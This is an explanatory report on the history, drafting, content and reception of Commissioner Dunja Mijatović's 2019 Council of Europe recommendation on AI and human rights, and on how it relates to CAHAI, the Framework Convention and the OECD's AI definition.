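At the May session the ministers also told their deputies to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. In September the deputies approved the mandate of an Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which worked until the end of 2021. Its successor negotiated a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, which the ministers adopted on 17 May 2024, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports. It opened for signature on 5 September that year.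 By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Japan and the EU, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. An encyclopaedia article, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, says the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the treaty still needed at least four more ratifications, including three by member states, and was not yet in force.

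Mijatović's recommendation was not part of this process. The ministers did not mention it in their decision of 17 May, although they reaffirmed her right to visit every member state. Finland's stocktaking, dated the day the recommendation came out, mentions her round table and her office's anniversary but not her work on AI, perhaps because officials had written it earlier. In October 2019, a Council of Europe (2019) information note listed the recommendation separately from CAHAI, under other work on AI. Her office could send someone to CAHAI's meetings, but without a vote. Even a legal newsletter confused the two that autumn. Witkowska (2019) described both under the headline *Ad hoc committee issues recommendation on AI and human rights*, which credits CAHAI with a text the Commissioner had published four months before the committee existed.

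## Who wrote the recommendation, who was consulted, and how did its ideas develop?

In the recommendation, Mijatović thanks two outside contributors, Nani Jansen Reventlow and Jonathan McCully, for helping to prepare the text. Both were lawyers at the Digital Freedom Fund, and Jansen Reventlow had sat on the human rights panel in Helsinki. Mijatović does not say in the acknowledgement which passages they worked on or when they began. Her staff presumably did much of the drafting.

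The Digital Freedom Fund (2018) launched on 25 January 2018 to support strategic litigation on digital rights in Europe, meaning court cases that aim to change the law or official practice for many people besides the claimant. It funds NGOs and individuals who bring these cases and helps campaigners coordinate their work. Its first funders included the Open Society Foundation and Omidyar Network. David Kaye, whose UN report is one of the five texts the recommendation builds on, belonged to the fund's "group of friends".

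Jansen Reventlow led the fund from the start. According to Columbia Law School's *Nani Jansen Reventlow*, she had overseen the Media Legal Defence Initiative's litigation from 2011 to 2016 and worked on free expression cases before the European Court of Human Rights and other international bodies. Mijatović had also worked on media freedom, so the two may have known each other before Helsinki, but no document explains how they came to work together. Lawyers who bring such cases need evidence and someone to sue, and the recommendation covers both in detail. The fund's lawyers may have shaped those parts, though any human rights lawyer in the Commissioner's office could have written them.

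### ECNL's part in the drafting

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) works on laws affecting civil society organisations. In *AI systems should respect freedom of assembly and association* (2019), published two days after the recommendation, it wrote that it had also "engaged in the drafting process" and that the final text reflected all its proposals on civic space, meaning people's freedom to organise, protest and speak out. It welcomed the section on freedom of assembly and association, the use of outside experts in impact assessments, the separate step on privacy, and the provisions on remedies.

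ECNL probably did contribute, since it made this claim publicly and at once, when Mijatović's office could easily have contradicted it. The extent of its influence is harder to judge, because an outsider who hasn't seen its proposals cannot know whether they changed the draft or asked for things already in it. An advocacy group also has an interest in claiming credit for a good result.

A later account, ECNL's *Responsible AI*, is more modest. It mentions examples ECNL supplied of how AI can help people exercise their civic rights and how it can counter the harm that automated systems do to those rights. In early 2019 ECNL also became an observer on the separate expert committee drafting the ministers' recommendation on algorithms, and it commented on that draft too. ECNL's involvement in both recommendations is therefore one possible reason for any similarities between them.

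### Meetings on the same theme

Mijatović and her staff discussed AI at several other meetings in these months, but the available records do not describe any of them as a consultation on a draft.

The first was her office's round table with human rights defenders in Helsinki on 13 and 14 December 2018. More than 40 people took part, according to a Council of Europe report (2019). The session on technology was mostly about surveillance and deception. Experts described phishing, spyware and a fake NGO called Voiceless Victims, which claimed to defend workers in Qatar and tried to trick activists into revealing sensitive information. They also explained how defenders could use satellite images and data analysis to document abuses.

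The round-table report contains little about AI. One paragraph covers the lack of transparency and safeguards, and the next leaves open whether existing monitoring and redress will be adequate. The stated purpose of the discussions was to help the office target its support for human rights defenders. The participants' worries about surveillance may have influenced the recommendation's passages on freedom of assembly, but the report does not mention a forthcoming document on AI.

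In the same month Mijatović met Michael O'Flaherty, the director of the EU's rights agency. In her annual report, she listed AI among the subjects on which they compared priorities, along with asylum, civil society and national human rights institutions. This too was contact about AI in general rather than consultation on the recommendation.

On 4 March 2019, six days after her Helsinki speech, Mijatović told the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions in Geneva that she intended to emphasise AI. Several institutions replied that they were interested in developing work on it. The meeting would have been a good opportunity to ask for comments, since the recommendation gives such institutions a role. She recorded no such request in her quarterly report, but a summary this short could easily omit one.

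On 16 April, Mijatović took part in an event at Stanford University. On a closing panel about regulation and national strategies, she called for existing international standards to be better known and followed, according to the Council of Europe's *2nd Quarterly Activity Report 2019* (2019). This was another contact on the theme of AI, only four weeks before the recommendation was published. On 7 May, she also presented AI as one of her priorities to Eamon Gilmore, the EU's special representative for human rights.

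The documented input to the draft therefore comes from two lawyers and one civil society group.

### No sign of an open consultation

No published draft of the recommendation has been found, nor any open call for comments on it. By contrast, the Council of Europe's *Have your say on the draft recommendation* (2019), dated 1 August, shows that a steering committee invited the public to comment on the ministers' draft text on algorithms, and that the experts planned to review the replies in September. ECNL's involvement suggests that Mijatović may have asked selected organisations for comments privately, which would leave little trace.

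In step two of the recommendation, Mijatović says states should consult the public at least when they procure an AI system and when they assess its effects on human rights, and should publish the relevant information in advance. This standard covers states' use of AI systems, so she did not break it by drafting non-binding advice with a small group.

The reasoning behind step two still partly applies here, because people who must apply a rule often notice problems that its drafters miss. All the contributors whose names are known came from organisations that defend rights. No available record shows comments on the draft from agencies that run AI systems or companies that sell them.

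### From the comment to the ten steps

The ten steps cover impact assessment, public consultation, the private sector, transparency, independent oversight, non-discrimination, data protection, several freedoms together with the right to work, remedies, and AI literacy. They come with a checklist of things to do and avoid. Some of this was already in the July 2018 comment and the Helsinki speech, but the recommendation is far more specific about who should do what.

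| Idea | Comment, July 2018 | Helsinki speech, February 2019 | Recommendation, May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Absent | States should push companies to assess their systems | Step one: public authorities assess their own systems, with outside review |
| AI literacy | For all citizens, especially the young | For the population, particularly in schools | Step ten: for the public, officials, courts and police |
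| National human rights structures | Should be ready for new types of discrimination | States should empower them to work on AI | Possible outside reviewers in step one; better knowledge of AI in step ten |
| Independent oversight | Absent | States should strengthen it | Step five: independent bodies able to investigate and intervene |
| Facial recognition | A danger to several freedoms, with no specific proposal | Absent | Step eight: strict regulation |
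| Remedies | Existing duty to provide them for intrusions into private life | No specific proposal | Step nine: an effective remedy, with a person or organisation always responsible |
| Right to work | Absent | Absent | Step eight: monitoring of jobs gained and lost, and retraining |

AI literacy and the national structures appear in all three texts, and the proposals for both became more practical. In 2018 Mijatović mainly wanted citizens to understand AI. By May 2019 she also wanted officials, judges and police officers to understand it, which makes sense if they are to carry out or enforce the other nine steps. At first the national structures were only to be "equipped" for new problems, but later they were bodies that might review a government's own systems. Many of them would need more money and technical staff to do that.

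The comment vaguely demanded "strict regulations" on AI. Step eight calls specifically for strict regulation of facial recognition, partly because people may stay away from a demonstration if the police can identify everyone there.

Step nine addresses the opening line of Mijatović's speech, that she could not sue an algorithm. It requires that responsibility for a violation always lie with a person or an organisation, even if no human ordered the decision. Someone affected by an automated decision should at least be able to have a human intervene and take their views into account. This is more useful than the complaint in the speech because it gives legislators a rule they can write into law, though a claimant would still have to find out that a system was involved. Step four addresses this by requiring authorities to make the use of AI identifiable wherever it has a meaningful effect on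 someone's rights.

The right to work is the only idea in the table that first appears in May. Neither earlier text discusses jobs lost to automation, and no available document shows who proposed the passage. It also fits poorly with facial recognition and free speech in step eight. The drafters may have added it late and then had to find a place for it, but that is a guess.

The other steps have clearer precedents. Step three asks states to apply existing UN and Council of Europe standards on business and human rights to companies that develop or use AI, much as the comment had. Step six requires special scrutiny of AI in law enforcement, including independent audits for discrimination before the police use a system. Mijatović had raised this five days earlier in a Human Rights Comment on ethnic profiling, which asked states to regulate machine learning in police work and invest in AI literacy,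 so her office was evidently using the same ideas in two texts at once.

The round-table report of 29 March makes it harder to tell when the detail entered the draft. Its advice to states on AI repeats the July 2018 comment almost word for word on transparency, education and national structures. It recommends impact assessments only for new rules that affect civil society organisations, not for AI. So six weeks before publication, the office was still issuing its old position. The drafters may have developed the specific steps very late, or the staff who wrote up the round table may have reused an approved text while colleagues worked on a better one. The second explanation seems more likely, because Mijatović had already asked for impact assessments in February.

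### How step one works

Step one of the recommendation makes public authorities responsible for assessing AI systems, whereas the Helsinki speech had mentioned only companies. The recommendation says states should pass a law setting out how authorities carry out human rights impact assessments, similar to those they already make for new regulations or data protection.

Before buying or developing a new system, an authority must itself assess how the system might affect rights, given the system's nature, context, scope and purpose. It must also assess the systems it already has. An independent oversight body, or an outside researcher or auditor with the right expertise, then reviews the system, and authorities should consider involving national human rights structures. The outside review matters because an agency that has spent money on a system has little reason to look hard for faults in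 it.

Besides the algorithm, both assessments have to cover how officials collect or influence the input data, how they interpret the results, and whether people keep meaningful control of the system. In the Estonian benefits case, for example, an audit of the software alone could have missed the gaps in the health records.

What happens next depends on the findings:

- If a planned system poses a real risk of violating human rights, the assessment must set out measures to prevent or reduce the risk.
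- If the authority is already using the system, it should suspend it immediately until those measures are in place.
- If the risk cannot be reduced in a meaningful way, no public authority should use the system.
- If a violation has already occurred, the authority must remedy it at once and take steps against a repetition.

The suspension rule is the most demanding part of the recommendation. An authority has to stop using a system while it makes repairs, which gives it a strong reason to assess the system properly before introducing it. But suspension can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. An agency that switches off the software behind its benefits decisions may have too few staff to replace it, and claimants could wait months for their money. The rule also gives authorities a reason not to report real risks in their self-assessments, since they would lose the use of their systems.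 Much therefore depends on the outside reviewer and how strictly they interpret "real risk".

Authorities must publish the assessments and repeat them regularly, including at each new phase of a system's life. They should not buy from a supplier whose refusal to waive confidentiality would block an assessment or its publication. Kaye and the Council of Europe's experts had made similar demands in 2018. The demand to immediately suspend systems already in use is much firmer than any Mijatović had made in the comment or the speech.

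### The definition of an AI system

The recommendation defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes recommendations, predictions or decisions for a given set of objectives. The system uses information from machines or people to perceive its surroundings, turns what it perceives into a model, manually or automatically, and derives results from the model.

This definition is broad. It includes models built by hand, so it arguably covers software that merely applies criteria chosen by a committee, like the ranking tools in the Parcoursup case. That suits a text about people's rights, since a simple formula can lead to unfair treatment of an applicant, as machine learning can. But it could also burden authorities with assessing a lot of ordinary software. When ECNL later advised on a possible treaty, it wanted a clear distinction between machine learning and simpler automated decisions,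 with rules that vary by a system's complexity.

Eight days after Mijatović published the recommendation, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles on AI with a very similar definition. Both definitions describe a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. The OECD adds that humans define the objectives, that the results influence real or virtual environments, and that systems vary in how autonomously they work. It leaves out the Commissioner's step-by-step account of how a system reaches its results.

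Coincidence alone is unlikely to explain how close the two texts are, but the direction of any borrowing is unknown. An OECD group of over 50 experts from government, industry, civil society, trade unions, universities and the technical community met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Its work included a common understanding of what an AI system is and a framework for the stages of its life. Someone working on the Commissioner's text could have seen this work, and the recommendation also refers to an AI system's lifecycle. The dates make it less likely that the OECD group borrowed from the recommendation, though it could have done so if drafts circulated privately. Both texts could also have drawn on an earlier source, since computer scientists had long described AI as machines that perceive an environment and act on it.

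### Publication and first reception

Mijatović published the recommendation on 14 May 2019. In the press release she called protecting human rights from AI "one of the key factors that will define the world we live in", a slight variation on the opening of her Helsinki speech. She addressed the recommendation to member states but wrote that its principles concern anyone who significantly influences the development, use or effects of an AI system.

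She intended to use the recommendation as a "toolkit" in her talks with governments, national human rights structures and the people and companies involved in AI. Her office cannot give orders, so this was a realistic plan. On a country visit, she could use the checklist to ask a minister whether anyone had assessed a particular system. The recommendation's effect would therefore depend on how often she raised it. On 23 May she discussed AI with the Council of Europe's Gender Equality Commission, and in June she spoke at the opening of RightsCon in Tunis, where she asked for more funding and digital training for human rights defenders.

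The general press took little notice. More than 280 news items covered the Commissioner's work between April and June, but her quarterly report lists only two outlets under AI, the Italian news agency ANSA and the website Tiscali. It lists more than 60 for her work on migration, which included a recommendation on rescuing migrants at sea. The list omits the trade press, but that can't explain such a large difference. Migrants were drowning in the Mediterranean and governments were fighting over who should take them in, while the AI recommendation mostly dealt with procedures.

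Specialists paid more attention. Biometric Update led with facial recognition, the part that mattered most to its readers. On 24 May, the International Ombudsman Institute forwarded the Council of Europe's summary to its members, who were among the people Mijatović wanted to reach. In June, *Council Of Europe Publish Recommendations For The Regulation Of AI* (2019), from the law firm Reed Smith, presented the recommendation as advice for those developing or using AI.

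The most important early response came from Access Now, one of the groups behind the Toronto Declaration. When the Committee of Ministers' draft on algorithms was open for comment, Access Now's *Algorithmic accountability* suggested bringing parts of it into line with other Council of Europe statements, in particular by adopting language from the Commissioner's recommendation. The recommendation could therefore influence a text that governments would adopt, even though no government had approved it, but the request alone does not show that the experts followed it.

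Four years later, the Commissioner found in the Council of Europe's *Human rights by Design* that member states had acted on some of the recommendation's ten areas, but inconsistently, and that public authorities tended to get involved too late.
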